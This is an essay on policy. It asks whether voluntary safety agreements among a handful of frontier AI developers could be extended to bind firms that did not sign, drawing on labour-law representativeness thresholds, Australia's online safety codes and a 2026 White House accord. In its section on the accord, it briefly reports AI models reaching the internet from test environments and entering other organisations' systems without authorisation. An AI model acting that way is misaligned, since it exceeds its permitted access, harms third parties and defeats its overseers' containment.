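# Counting consent among a handful of frontier AI developers

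## How an agreement among AI developers could bind those who did not sign

A frontier developer is a firm that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. About five firms lead the field, and several of them have publicly promised to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and let outside auditors check the results. Each promise binds only the firm that makes it, so a competitor that has made no such promise can train its next model without the checks and save the time and money they require.

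Other industries have faced the same difficulty, and governments have sometimes dealt with it by extension, which means making an agreement among some firms binding on others in the same industry. In the Netherlands, for example, the labour minister can make a wage agreement binding on a whole sector, but only if the employers behind it already employ a substantial majority of the sector's workers. This condition is a representativeness threshold, the minimum share of an industry that must support an agreement before the government can extend it. A Dutch sector may contain thousands of employers, while there are only a handful of frontier AI developers. It is unclear whether such a test gives sensible answers for so few firms, or what it should count.

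### Four steps and a fraction

Suppose that five firms train frontier models and three of them agree to let an outside auditor examine every new model before release. Extending this agreement to the other two requires terms exact enough to apply to companies that did not help draft them.

A public authority then works out what share of the industry the three firms represent. For this it needs a roll, the list of firms whose consent it counts. If the share reaches the threshold, the authority adopts the terms by an order or a regulation, perhaps after removing clauses that would harm customers or shut out competitors. From then on the terms also bind every non-signatory, meaning a firm in the industry that has not signed. The two companies that stayed out must admit the auditor, and the authority can penalise them if they refuse.

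If *s* of the *n* firms on the roll support the agreement, their share is *s/n*, and the authority may go ahead when that share is at least the threshold *t*. In the example the share is 3/5, or 60%. This is a head count, in which each firm has one vote. In a weighted vote, each firm's vote is proportional to some measure of its size, such as revenue or compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models). The share is then the supporters' total weight divided by the total weight of the roll.

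Both the number of consenting firms and the roll of firms they are counted against can be disputed. If three of the five firms on the roll consent, the share is 60%. If one of the two refusing firms has fallen behind and the authority removes it from the roll, the share rises to 75%. If the authority instead adds three non-consenting firms whose models trail the leaders by a few months, the share drops to 37.5%. The agreement clears a threshold of one half with a roll of four or five firms and misses it with a roll of eight, although no firm has changed its mind. Whoever writes the roll may therefore decide the result before anyone votes. A single disputed name hardly changes the share in a sector with thousands of employers, but among five firms each name is worth 20 percentage points. With so few firms, thresholds of 41% and 60% are also the same in practice, because both require three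 firms to consent.

The number of supporters is also uncertain. A firm can sign part of a text, or praise it without signing. It can accept a voluntary audit but oppose a law that makes the audit compulsory, so its signature overstates its support for a binding rule. Counting signatures can also understate support, at least in principle. A company that refuses to take on a burden alone would be counted as an opponent, even if it would welcome a rule that put the same burden on its rivals.

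### The calls for pacing in September 2026

The heads of leading AI laboratories publicly moved towards a common position on Saturday 12 September 2026. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier", which called for AI models' capabilities to improve more slowly. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that he agreed, and Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right" (Brewster, 2026, *'Dario is right'*). A few days earlier, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had left the industry and accused the two companies of gambling with people's lives, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

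Reporters disagreed on how many firms had joined the call. Brewster counted three chief executives of top AI companies. Berkowitz (2026) wrote in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours the four biggest AI labs had endorsed a slower pace. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, also backed the call. Any threshold would have needed agreement on which group these three or four were a share of.

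The larger obstacle to binding other developers was that Altman and Musk, in their replies, endorsed slower development without specifying how much slower a company should go, how to measure the pace, or how long the restraint would last. It remained unclear how far the companies would go in imposing limits or safety checks, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (2026). A regulator who wanted to bind the rest of the industry to the position of 12 September would have had no common terms to put in an order.

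### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Seventeen days later, on 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a document setting out terms with six of them. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI and Greg Brockman, the company's president, for OpenAI. The chief executives of Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chipmaker Nvidia (Jensen Huang) also signed (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The White House calls the document the Accord on Super Intelligence, using the administration's new official term for AI in general. The document's own title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

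The Accord is short, a page of text and a page of signatures. Its core is a set of four layers of controls and audits for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out:

- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and after release. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they should also keep models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
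- An internal team checks that the controls, the monitoring and the detection of problems work, and that the company fixes what they turn up.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from the teams that run the controls and from both sets of auditors, and sees to it that the company repairs the faults.

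Recent incidents prompted the clause about hacking. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed testing incidents of their own. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. None of the four layers sets a pace for development, although three of the people who had called for slower progress on 12 September, or their companies, took part.

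The Accord's measures are all voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no new regulatory requirements, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). The text says it may in time make sense to turn the measures into law, and such a law could apply to companies that never signed. It does not specify a date, an authority, or the share of the industry whose agreement would start the process.

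Zuckerberg told reporters that the Accord was a start and would not be the only thing the companies ever did. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei also called it "a start", whereas David Sacks, an AI adviser to Trump, treated the matter as settled and declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. These remarks would be poor evidence for an official counting supporters of a binding version, because six executives consented to a page of voluntary measures and nobody asked them on that occasion whether they would accept the same page as law.

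Of the four steps of an extension, the Accord has the agreement, though a loose one. Rugaber and colleagues reported that some experts objected to its vague, broad language, and that the companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures. Vagueness matters little to a signatory, which interprets its own promise, but much more to a non-signatory that faces a penalty and must find out what "robust internal controls" are. The standards that the six firms mean to work out at their meetings might be precise enough to extend, but they would be a different text, which a firm's signature from September 2026 would not obviously cover.

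The next step requires a public authority with power to check the share and adopt the terms, and the agreement falls further short here. Trump said on the day that a committee of about ten people would watch over the enterprise and that he would name someone to oversee the agreement after consulting the industry. On 4 October he named four officials to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", with Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, at its head. The force has no statutory authority (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It is to reach out to consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Such a consultation gathers opinions from well beyond the industry but does not end in a vote.

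An American agency can bind private firms only under powers that Congress has given it. Extending the Accord would therefore require a statute, even one that only set a threshold and appointed an official to apply it. At the end of September 2026, the prospects for one were poor. Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap at a time when Trump opposed federal legislation and Congress was at an impasse, with House Speaker Mike Johnson calling consensus "elusive". Londono (2026) takes a friendlier view in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He considers the document in many ways a positive step and a path towards a standard of self-regulation, but says other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

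### Four agreements, four industries

The Accord was the latest in a series. In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments on testing and information-sharing from Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. Michigan Public (2023) reported that then, too, the White House had no exact plan for holding companies to their word. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists eight more firms that joined that September, including the software company Adobe, the data contractor Palantir and Nvidia. In May 2024 sixteen companies from several continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, promising to publish the levels of risk at which they would hold a model back. The European Union followed in 2025 with a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks,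 and 26 firms had signed all of it by the start of August.

The table shows what share of each list the six signatories of the 2026 Accord would make up in a head count if that list were the roll.

| Agreement | Signatories | Share that also signed the 2026 Accord |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | 4 of 7 (57%) |
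| White House commitments with the September 2023 additions | The seven above, with Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | 5 of 15 (33%) |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 (original signatories) | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, xAI, Zhipu AI | 5 of 16 (31%) |
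| EU code of practice, August 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 19 others | 3 of 26 (12%) |
| White House Accord, September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | 6 of 6 (100%) |

With a threshold of one half, the same six firms would be enough to speak for the industry as the White House defined it in July 2023, but they would fall well short under its definition two months later. The unanimity in the last row is uninformative because that row counts only signatories, who by definition all agreed.

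Each list covers a different part of the industry. The seven firms that signed in July 2023 were large American developers and the cloud companies that sell their models, along with one start-up. The firms added in September mostly build products on AI or supply it with data and chips. The Seoul list added firms from the United Arab Emirates (G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute), South Korea (Naver and Samsung), France (Mistral AI) and China (Zhipu AI). Many of the European code's signatories are small companies that are not frontier developers. The Accord's signatories are all American, but they do not include Microsoft or Amazon, which had signed all the earlier agreements. Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are on every list.

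A developer can be missing from a list of signatories for several reasons. Meta publicly refused to sign the European code. xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, so an official counting consent would have to decide whether to record it as a supporter, a refuser or a partial supporter. The EU opened its code to any provider of general-purpose models, whereas companies join a White House ceremony by invitation. A government that based its list of developers on past signatories would partly reproduce earlier decisions about whom to invite.

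Widening the roll to keep one signatory can lower the share of companies on it that have signed, as Nvidia's case shows. Nvidia's main business is selling chips to companies that train models, so an official could well leave it off a roll limited to frontier developers, and the Accord would then have five signatures that count. If the official instead chose a roll of important AI companies, Nvidia would count as the sixth, but Microsoft, Amazon and many others would have an equal claim to be included, and none of them has signed.

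### Binding outsiders without a count

Governments have already turned voluntary commitments on AI into duties without asking what share of the industry agreed. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the commitments as a bridge to government action and announced that an executive order was in preparation. The order, issued that October, placed reporting duties on developers of very large models, whether or not they had signed the commitments. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

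European law has a mechanism closer to extension. Under the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, providers of general-purpose models can follow the code of practice to show that they meet their legal duties. The Act as adopted also let the European Commission approve such a code and give it "general validity" throughout the Union. Officials were to judge whether the code was adequate, but the Act required no minimum number of signatories. Refusing to sign, as Meta did, does not remove a provider's duties under the Act, and a provider that does not follow the code must show by other means that it meets them.

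Other statutes, such as California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, apply directly to developers and involve no agreement among firms. Neither the Californian statute nor the European one contains a representativeness threshold, so anyone who proposes one for frontier AI has to explain what counting the firms that consent would add.

### What a rule for AI would have to settle

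Some argue that consent is worth counting, because terms that most of the industry has accepted are likely to be workable and because the count keeps a minority from imposing its preferences on everyone else. Others would have the legislature write the rules and bind firms whether or not they agree. On a stricter view, no developer should be bound by a private agreement it has not accepted, so the agreement would have to be unanimous.

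If governments do count consent, they must choose between a head count, a weighted vote, and a double threshold, which requires both a minimum number of firms and a minimum share of some weight. The choice matters a great deal when firms are few and unequal. A large enough company could hold a veto, since its refusal alone would keep the threshold from being met, and that company might be the one whose conduct prompted the agreement.

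Deciding which firms to count is harder for AI developers than for Dutch employers. A developer in China may compete with American firms for the same customers but lie outside the reach of an American regulator, and it is not obvious that a government should count the consent of a company it cannot bind. Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and a developer's signature does not commit the people who run copies of its model. The set of developers also changes quickly. Inflection signed in 2023 and at Seoul but did not sign the Accord, while xAI, which was announced only in July 2023, is one of the Accord's six signatories. A firm founded next year will have had no vote on rules that may decide whether it can enter the market.

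## The case for a threshold of consent

Some AI developers might accept a costly safety measure if they knew their rivals would have to adopt it too, and extension can give them that assurance. A threshold of consent addresses the separate danger that a government will turn terms that suit only one or two firms into a general rule.

### The gain from staying out

Suppose five firms of equal size could report dangerous faults in their models to one another. Taking part costs a firm 10 a year, and every participant gives each of the five firms, itself included, a benefit worth 3. The table shows a firm's net payoff for each possible number of participants.

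| Firms taking part | Net gain of each participant | Net gain of each firm outside |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | −7 | 3 |
| 2 | −4 | 6 |
| 3 | −1 | 9 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 5 | – |

If all five take part, each receives 15, pays 10 and nets 5. But any one of them could do better by leaving. With four participants, the fifth firm still receives 12 and pays nothing, while the others net only 2. Joining adds 3 to a firm's own benefit and 10 to its costs, so it loses 7 by joining, however many others have joined. If all five consider only their own accounts, nobody takes part and nobody gains anything, although every firm would be better off if all of them took part.

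Suppose now that the government will extend the terms to all five firms once four support them. The fifth firm then gains nothing by holding out, because the terms bind it and it nets 5 whether or not it signs. The four supporters net 5 each instead of 2.

The firm that would be fourth to sign faces a less simple choice. If it refuses and the three supporters carry on alone, it nets 9, more than the 5 it would get under extension. But the three would then lose 1 each, so they would be unlikely to carry on for long. An agreement can remove the temptation to refuse with a clause that no firm has to act until enough have signed. The fourth firm would then get 0 by refusing, rather than the 5 it would get by signing.

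The example makes extension look better by giving all five firms the same costs. If taking part cost the fifth firm 16, extension would leave it with a loss of 1 while its rivals netted 5 each. The signatures of four firms show that the terms are worth the cost to them, but are weaker evidence about a firm that works differently. Labour law often allows for such differences. Hayter and Visser (2018), in *Collective Agreements*, a comparison of extension across countries for the International Labour Organization (ILO), report that ministers usually hear from the firms an extension would bind before deciding, and that some ministers can exempt individual firms.

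Swiss officials used similar reasoning in 1941, and again in the 1950s, to justify extending wage agreements. Employers who kept to an agreement were losing business to competitors who paid less, and they could escape the agreement by leaving their association. The government argued that extension would remove the incentive to leave, and that employers who expected an extension would be more willing to sign an agreement. This second effect may matter more for AI, where the one recent agreement is too loose to extend as it stands. A developer that will not promise outside audits while a rival can skip them might promise them if the rival had to do the same.

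### Why officials ask for a representative agreement

In 1951 the ILO, a United Nations agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labour standards, adopted a recommendation on collective agreements, number 91. Its officials had observed that, without extension, some employers in an industry accepted obligations while others escaped them and practised, perhaps without meaning to, "a sort of 'social dumping'". Some delegates objected that a public authority which extended an agreement would destroy its voluntary character. The drafting committee met them partway, as Hayter and Visser recount. It left extension to each government's discretion instead of making it automatic, and it listed conditions that national law might attach:

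- The agreement already covers a number of employers and workers that the authority considers "sufficiently representative".
- As a general rule, a party to the agreement has asked for the extension.
- The employers and workers whom the extension would bind have had a chance to comment.

The recommendation sets no percentage. Most countries that have since chosen one require at least half, though they differ in whom they count. Latvia requires 60% of the sector's employees, and Brazilian law requires the approval of three-quarters of the workers and employers affected. Swiss law requires at least half of the employers as well as half of the employees, so part of its test counts every firm equally. Other countries usually count employees, which in effect weights each firm's vote by the size of its workforce.

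American law had a comparable test eighteen years before the ILO's. The National Industrial Recovery Act (U.S. Congress, 1933) let the President approve "codes of fair competition" that trade associations drew up for their own industries. An approved code set the standard for the whole trade, and a firm that broke it committed a misdemeanour and could be fined up to $500 for each day of the offence.

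Section 3(a) made approval of a code depend on several findings. The association had to be "truly representative" of its trade and could not unfairly restrict who could join. The code could not be designed to promote monopolies or to eliminate or oppress small enterprises. Section 6 let the President write rules to ensure that associations were representative, but Congress did not set the share of a trade that an association had to represent.

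The condition about membership guards against false majorities, since an association that admits only like-minded firms can always report that its members agree. The White House Accord, which companies signed by invitation, would have trouble meeting it. The Supreme Court struck down the code system in 1935 despite its test of representativeness, in part because Congress had given the President lawmaking power with too little guidance. A new American statute for AI therefore could not simply copy section 3(a).

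Wide support counts in an agreement's favour partly because firms know things about their own operations that officials do not. A developer that agrees to let auditors test every model before release has presumably worked out what the delay will cost and how much access its engineers can give. Hayter and Visser add that the parties to an agreement can fit its terms to their industry and renegotiate them quickly when technology changes.

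Five firms' judgements provide more evidence when the firms judge more independently. If each has a 70% chance of judging correctly whether a rule is workable, and each judges separately, a majority of the five will be right about 84% of the time. A majority of 101 such firms would almost never be wrong. If three of the five follow the market leader's opinion, the majority will always match that opinion and be right 70% of the time. Frontier developers hire from one another (Jacob Coxon, for example, has worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic), so their judgements are unlikely to be fully independent.

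Firms may also sign because the terms require little of them. The Accord's signatories, for instance, had already adopted or promised some of its measures. Their signatures are good evidence that a developer can tolerate those measures, but they do little to show that the measures would stop a dangerous release.

A threshold also limits what a few firms can impose on their rivals. Suppose two of five developers already employ large teams to test whether their models could help someone build a biological weapon. A rule requiring such teams would cost these two nothing extra and the other three a great deal, so the two might propose it for commercial reasons. If extension needs three supporters, they have to persuade at least one firm that would bear the new cost. The threshold does not protect a minority from a majority, so three firms that already had the teams could outvote two that did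 not. The 1933 Act's separate protection for small enterprises deals with roughly this case. Critics of wage extension make the same complaint, that it lets large enterprises impose terms on smaller ones and may keep new ones out of the market.

Portugal offers some evidence that representativeness matters. Until 2011 its labour minister could extend a wage agreement even if the employers' association behind it represented only a small part of the sector. In a 2016 study that Hayter and Visser summarise, Hijzen and Martins found that extension had harmed employment at firms outside the associations in the years after the financial crisis, and they attributed this to how unrepresentative the associations were. From 2012 the government required that an association's members employ at least half of the sector's workers before it would extend an agreement. The comparison with AI is loose, because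 the harm came through wage floors. Extended agreements may reduce employment among workers paid close to those floors in any case, according to IZA World of Labor's *Employment and wage effects of extending collective bargaining agreements*.

### Australia's online safety codes

Australia has applied a test of representation to technology companies. Under its Online Safety Act of 2021, the eSafety Commissioner, the country's online safety regulator, can ask a body that represents one section of the online industry to draft a code on harmful material. The commissioner's *Register of industry codes and industry standards for online safety* lists eight sections, including social media, search engines, app stores and internet providers. The commissioner can register a code that meets the Act's conditions. The code then binds every firm in the section, including those that took no part in drafting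 it, according to the commissioner's *Development of Phase 2 Industry Codes under the Online Safety Act* (2024).

The first round of codes dealt with the worst material, such as child sexual abuse and terrorist propaganda. In April 2022 the commissioner, Julie Inman Grant, sent notices to six industry associations, which submitted eight draft codes that November. She listed the drafts' faults in February 2023, and the associations sent revised versions at the end of March. She registered five codes in June and a sixth, for search engines, in September. She rejected the other two, which covered messaging services and a broad category that includes websites, and wrote binding standards to replace them. The eSafety Commissioner (2023) decided to prepare a standard for the websites category even though several associations had received the notice for that code, so having representative drafters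 was not enough to get a code registered.

The official papers contain little about how the eSafety Commissioner decided that an association represented its section of the industry. Communications Alliance and Digital Industry Group Inc (DIGI) submitted the social media code and stated that together they represented providers of social media. The commissioner's *Invitation to respond and/or submit amended draft code* (2023) discusses in detail the draft's treatment of terrorist material, its reporting deadlines and its definition of a user. It covers representation in a footnote, where she is "satisfied at this stage" that the two bodies meet the requirement. She gives no number of providers or users. Communications Alliance applied alone for the internet providers' code. Her *Summary of Reasons* (2023) justifies registering that code by the protections it contains, again without counting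 the companies behind it.

By 2024 the eSafety Commissioner was asking for more evidence of consultation. The second round of codes was meant to keep children away from pornography and other unsuitable material, but major pornography sites were not members of the associations that would draft them. The Commissioner therefore suggested that each application to register a code list the association's members, the other firms it represented and how it had involved them, and the firms it had approached without getting any input. She also wanted to know how many meetings the associations had held with non-members. If an association had made reasonable efforts to hear from a firm that did not engage, she would take this into account in deciding whether to register the code, which would bind that firm like any other. The industry associations welcomed the registration of the last codes in this round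 in September 2025, in a statement carried by Medianet (2025).

The available figures do not show what share of the industry took part. DIGI reports that more than 285 industry participants worked on the first round over 21 months, but does not give the total number of firms in the eight sections, so the participants could be most of them or only a small part. The list of representative bodies can also change. In July 2024 the commissioner added DIGI to the notice for equipment suppliers, and in August she removed a games association from the notice for websites, both at the industry's request. The Act (Federal Register of Legislation, 2021) also has a separate section for cases where no association represents part of the industry.

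The rules a company must follow can depend on where one section of an industry ends and another begins. The social media code applied to the social network X, but Australia's eSafety Commissioner argued that the company also had to comply with the standard she had written for messaging services. In *X Corp v eSafety Commissioner* (2026), Justice Raper of the Federal Court held that a service could not belong to both categories under the Act, and that the standard did not apply to X. Similar disputes are likely over AI, because one company may train frontier models, rent out computing power and run a social network. A statute would have to specify which of these businesses puts the company on the roll.

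Australia's experience shows that a government can bind a whole branch of the technology industry with a code that only some of its firms helped to write. It is weaker support for a numerical threshold, because none of these decisions reports one. The commissioner relied on the standing of the associations and, later, on whom they had consulted. That is sensible for hundreds of websites, since no official could ask each of them, but an official can ask all five frontier developers and count how many consent.

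### Equal votes among five firms

In a head count, the number of supporters an agreement needs is the threshold times the number of firms on the roll, rounded up. With a 55% threshold and five firms, that is 2.75, so three firms must consent. The table shows how many supporters common thresholds require on rolls of four to seven firms.

| Threshold | Roll of 4 | Roll of 5 | Roll of 6 | Roll of 7 |
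|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 55% | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 60% | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Two-thirds | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| 75% | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 90% | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |

With five firms, thresholds of more than half, 55% and 60% all require three firms, and thresholds of two-thirds, 75% and 80% all require four. Anything higher requires all five. A percentage borrowed from another industry may therefore draw distinctions that make no difference among five firms. The Dutch labour ministry, for instance, treats 60% of a sector's workers as always enough, and 55% as enough unless support is lopsided, for example between large and small firms. In a sector of 1,000 equal-sized employers, the two thresholds are 50 firms apart, but among five developers counted equally, both require three.

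With five firms, the choice of threshold decides how many unwilling firms the government may bind. If an agreement needs three supporters, the government can bind two unwilling firms, and any three firms can block the agreement. If it needs four, the government can bind only one, and any two can block. A legislature could write "four of the five" into the law instead of a percentage, but it would need a second rule for when a sixth firm is added.

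Adding one developer to the roll can change the result. Three supporters meet a 60% threshold on a roll of five but miss it on a roll of six. The threshold's wording also matters, because three of six satisfy "at least half" but not "more than half". Firms that dislike the agreement therefore have a reason to argue for a broad definition of a frontier developer, and firms that like it for a narrow one. The Accord would raise the same problem if its signatures counted as consent to a binding rule. If the roll includes only the five signatories that train models, support is 100%. Adding Microsoft and Amazon lowers it to 71%, which clears a threshold of two-thirds but misses one of 75%.

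How silence is counted can have the same effect. If three firms sign, one refuses and one does not answer, support is 60% of all five firms but 75% of the four that answered, and only the second figure meets a two-thirds threshold.

When each firm has one vote, a merger can change the level of support even if nobody changes their mind and the industry keeps the same models and computers. Suppose three of five firms support an agreement and two oppose it. If two of the supporters merge, they have one vote between them, and support falls from three in five to two in four, or 50%. If the two opponents merge instead, support rises to three in four. A company could also turn its research laboratory into a separate firm and claim a second vote. Weighted votes largely avoid these problems, but they require choosing a weight.

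### What a count adds to a meeting

If there are only five firms, a count may seem pointless, and it is if its only purpose is to find out which of them agree. An official can learn that by meeting the five chief executives for an afternoon. The official will also hear the reasons of those who disagree, which may be more useful than knowing that support stands at 60%. A count would add nothing that the people at the meeting did not already know.

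The count is also useful because the government can publish the rule before anyone signs. Without such a rule, an official who favours the agreement can describe three supporters out of five as broad consensus, while one who dislikes it can describe the same three as a divided industry. A firm cannot tell beforehand whether refusing will make any difference. If the law sets the threshold at four firms, every developer knows from the start that it will no longer benefit from refusing once four others have signed, and the firms can bargain over the terms with that in mind. Firms have no such assurance in a meeting, where the fifth can still walk out with the 12 from the earlier example.

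The Dutch extension law of 1937 required "an important majority", but until the 1990s nobody specified what that meant, so the decision lay largely with the minister. Hayter and Visser report that after economists and politicians had challenged the system, the ministry published its percentages for such a majority in 1999 to give extension more democratic legitimacy. Between 2012 and 2014 the ministry handled just over 100 requests a year, and those that drew no objections took five to eight weeks on average.

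A published threshold still leaves officials some discretion. The Dutch minister can extend an agreement with less than 55% support if conditions in the sector make it desirable, and did so for inland shipping, where the agreement contained a scheme to reduce overcapacity. Swiss law has a third requirement, that unions organise at least half of the sector's workers. The authorities extended agreements that failed it in 41.5% of their decisions between 1970 and 1998, and in 70% between 1999 and 2013. For AI, the greater weakness is the roll of firms whose consent is counted. If a law fixed the threshold at 60% but let an official settle the roll after the firms had declared their positions, that official would be almost as free as before. The law would need to fix the test for inclusion, and the date the official applies it, before the signing starts.

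A threshold on its own would also let the firms prevent any rule by declining to agree on one. The American and Australian systems both guarded against this. Under section 3(d) of the 1933 Act, the President could prescribe a code for a trade that had none if abuses were prevalent there. In February 2023 the Australian commissioner warned the associations that she would write a standard for any section whose code she did not register. Hayter and Visser consider such a threat, which scholars call the "shadow of hierarchy", necessary for self-regulation to succeed.

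## The case for legislating without the firms' consent

A count of consenting developers leaves out most of the people a safety rule protects. If a model helps someone build a biological weapon or break into a hospital's computers, the victims are unlikely to be among the five firms counted. But they elect the legislature, which is the simplest argument for having it write a rule that binds every developer, with or without their consent.

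### Costs and benefits outside the industry

Extension works well when the firms that bear the burden of a measure also gain from it. In the earlier example, five developers reported dangerous faults to one another, and each had a net gain of 5. The table adds two invented agreements that mainly affect people outside the firms.

| Terms that would bind all five firms | Net effect on each firm | Effect on the public | Firms in favour | Total effect |
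|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report dangerous faults to one another | +5 | 0 | 5 of 5 | +25 |
| Run costly safety tests before every release | −5 | +200 | 0 of 5 | +175 |
| Close models to outside researchers | +4 | −60 | 5 of 5 | −40 |

The release tests are worth far more than they cost, but every firm would lose from them even if its rivals had to run them too. They would therefore fail under any consent threshold, however low. Closing the models to researchers does more harm than good, yet every firm would support it.

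Real developers have more reason to care about the public than these figures reflect. An accident can lose them customers and bring lawsuits. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 prominent people at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for limits. Some firms might well vote for the release tests, but the public would then depend on the firms being willing to do so and staying willing once they had to pay for the tests.

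OpenAI has accepted the principle behind this argument. Its June 2026 blueprint for a federal law says that representative government should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI, not "private companies acting alone". Khan (2026) goes further in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the think tank Institute for Security and Technology. She argues that a government which merely ratified companies' proposals would not meet the spirit of a democratic process, and that policymakers need the capacity to develop their own proposals.

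### Terms that suit the signatories

Critics of the industry doubt that agreement among a few rivals is strong evidence for the merits of what they agreed. Karpf (2026) answered Amodei's September essay five days later in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He grants that Amodei is sincere, but objects that every proposal in the essay benefits Anthropic, which was already ahead of OpenAI commercially, and that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions.

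Karpf applies the point to Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside the labs, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He predicts that an evaluator who works beside Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay will eventually apply for a job at Anthropic. If the industry raises the evaluator's pay to match the engineers', the evaluator depends on the industry's money. He expects the result to resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed.

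In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) distrust the negotiations themselves. Antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to hold back production, so developers that want to slow down together have a reason to ask for an exemption. Hanley and Rao call that request "a ruse". They propose a structure for safety talks as a stopgap "until real leadership arrives in Washington". In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) also wants regulation but would not leave it to Anthropic and OpenAI.

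A statute would remove much of the antitrust difficulty. If Congress ordered five developers to delay their releases, each could comply without making an agreement with its competitors.

Part of Karpf's case is out of date. He wrote that Amodei trusted the industry to regulate itself, but by the end of November Amodei was saying that big technology companies should not be trusted to do so, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The worry about who drafts the terms remains, and it applies with some force to extension, because extension starts from a text written by the supporting firms.

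### Supervising five firms one by one

Extension spares a labour minister from negotiating with thousands of employers. With five developers there is much less work to save.

Khan also argues that government officials could assess frontier labs themselves, since there are only roughly five. OpenAI's blueprint would instead have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that evaluates AI models, certify private assessors to examine developers. The American government uses private assessors this way for cloud computing services because there are too many services for officials to check. Having officials assess the labs might be quicker to set up, since there are hardly any qualified private assessors yet, and easier to keep independent, since developers would not be paying their own examiners. Khan accepts that the work could grow as models multiply, so a mix of public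 and private assessors might be reasonable.

In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) sees the same weakness in an Illinois law. The law requires audits but lets each developer hire and pay its auditor, and he expects auditors to compete to cause their clients the least trouble. He wants federal rules on licences and conflicts of interest.

Bullock also points out that the government will act in an emergency whether or not it has a suitable law. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The controls were designed for other purposes, and Anthropic was given no hearing. Bullock takes no position on whether the danger justified the order. He thinks a statute should have set out beforehand who could give such an order and how a company could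 contest it.

### Proposals that bind by size and risk

The FRONTIER Act would regulate developers without asking for their consent. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July 2026. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explains that the bill's duties increase with a developer's size.

| Tier | Which developers it covers | Main duties |
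|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of development spending over three years | Also publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor to certify that it does |
| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of development spending over three years | Also retain a licensed verifier, which judges every six months whether the safety practices are adequate |

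The Department of Commerce would license private organisations as verifiers and could revoke their licences for biased or careless work. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend its development or release.

A developer's opinion of the bill has no effect on its duties. Companies of the same size fall into the same tier, regardless of which voluntary agreements they have signed. The top tier would probably contain about five companies, so the strictest duties would apply to roughly the same companies whose consent would count toward a threshold.

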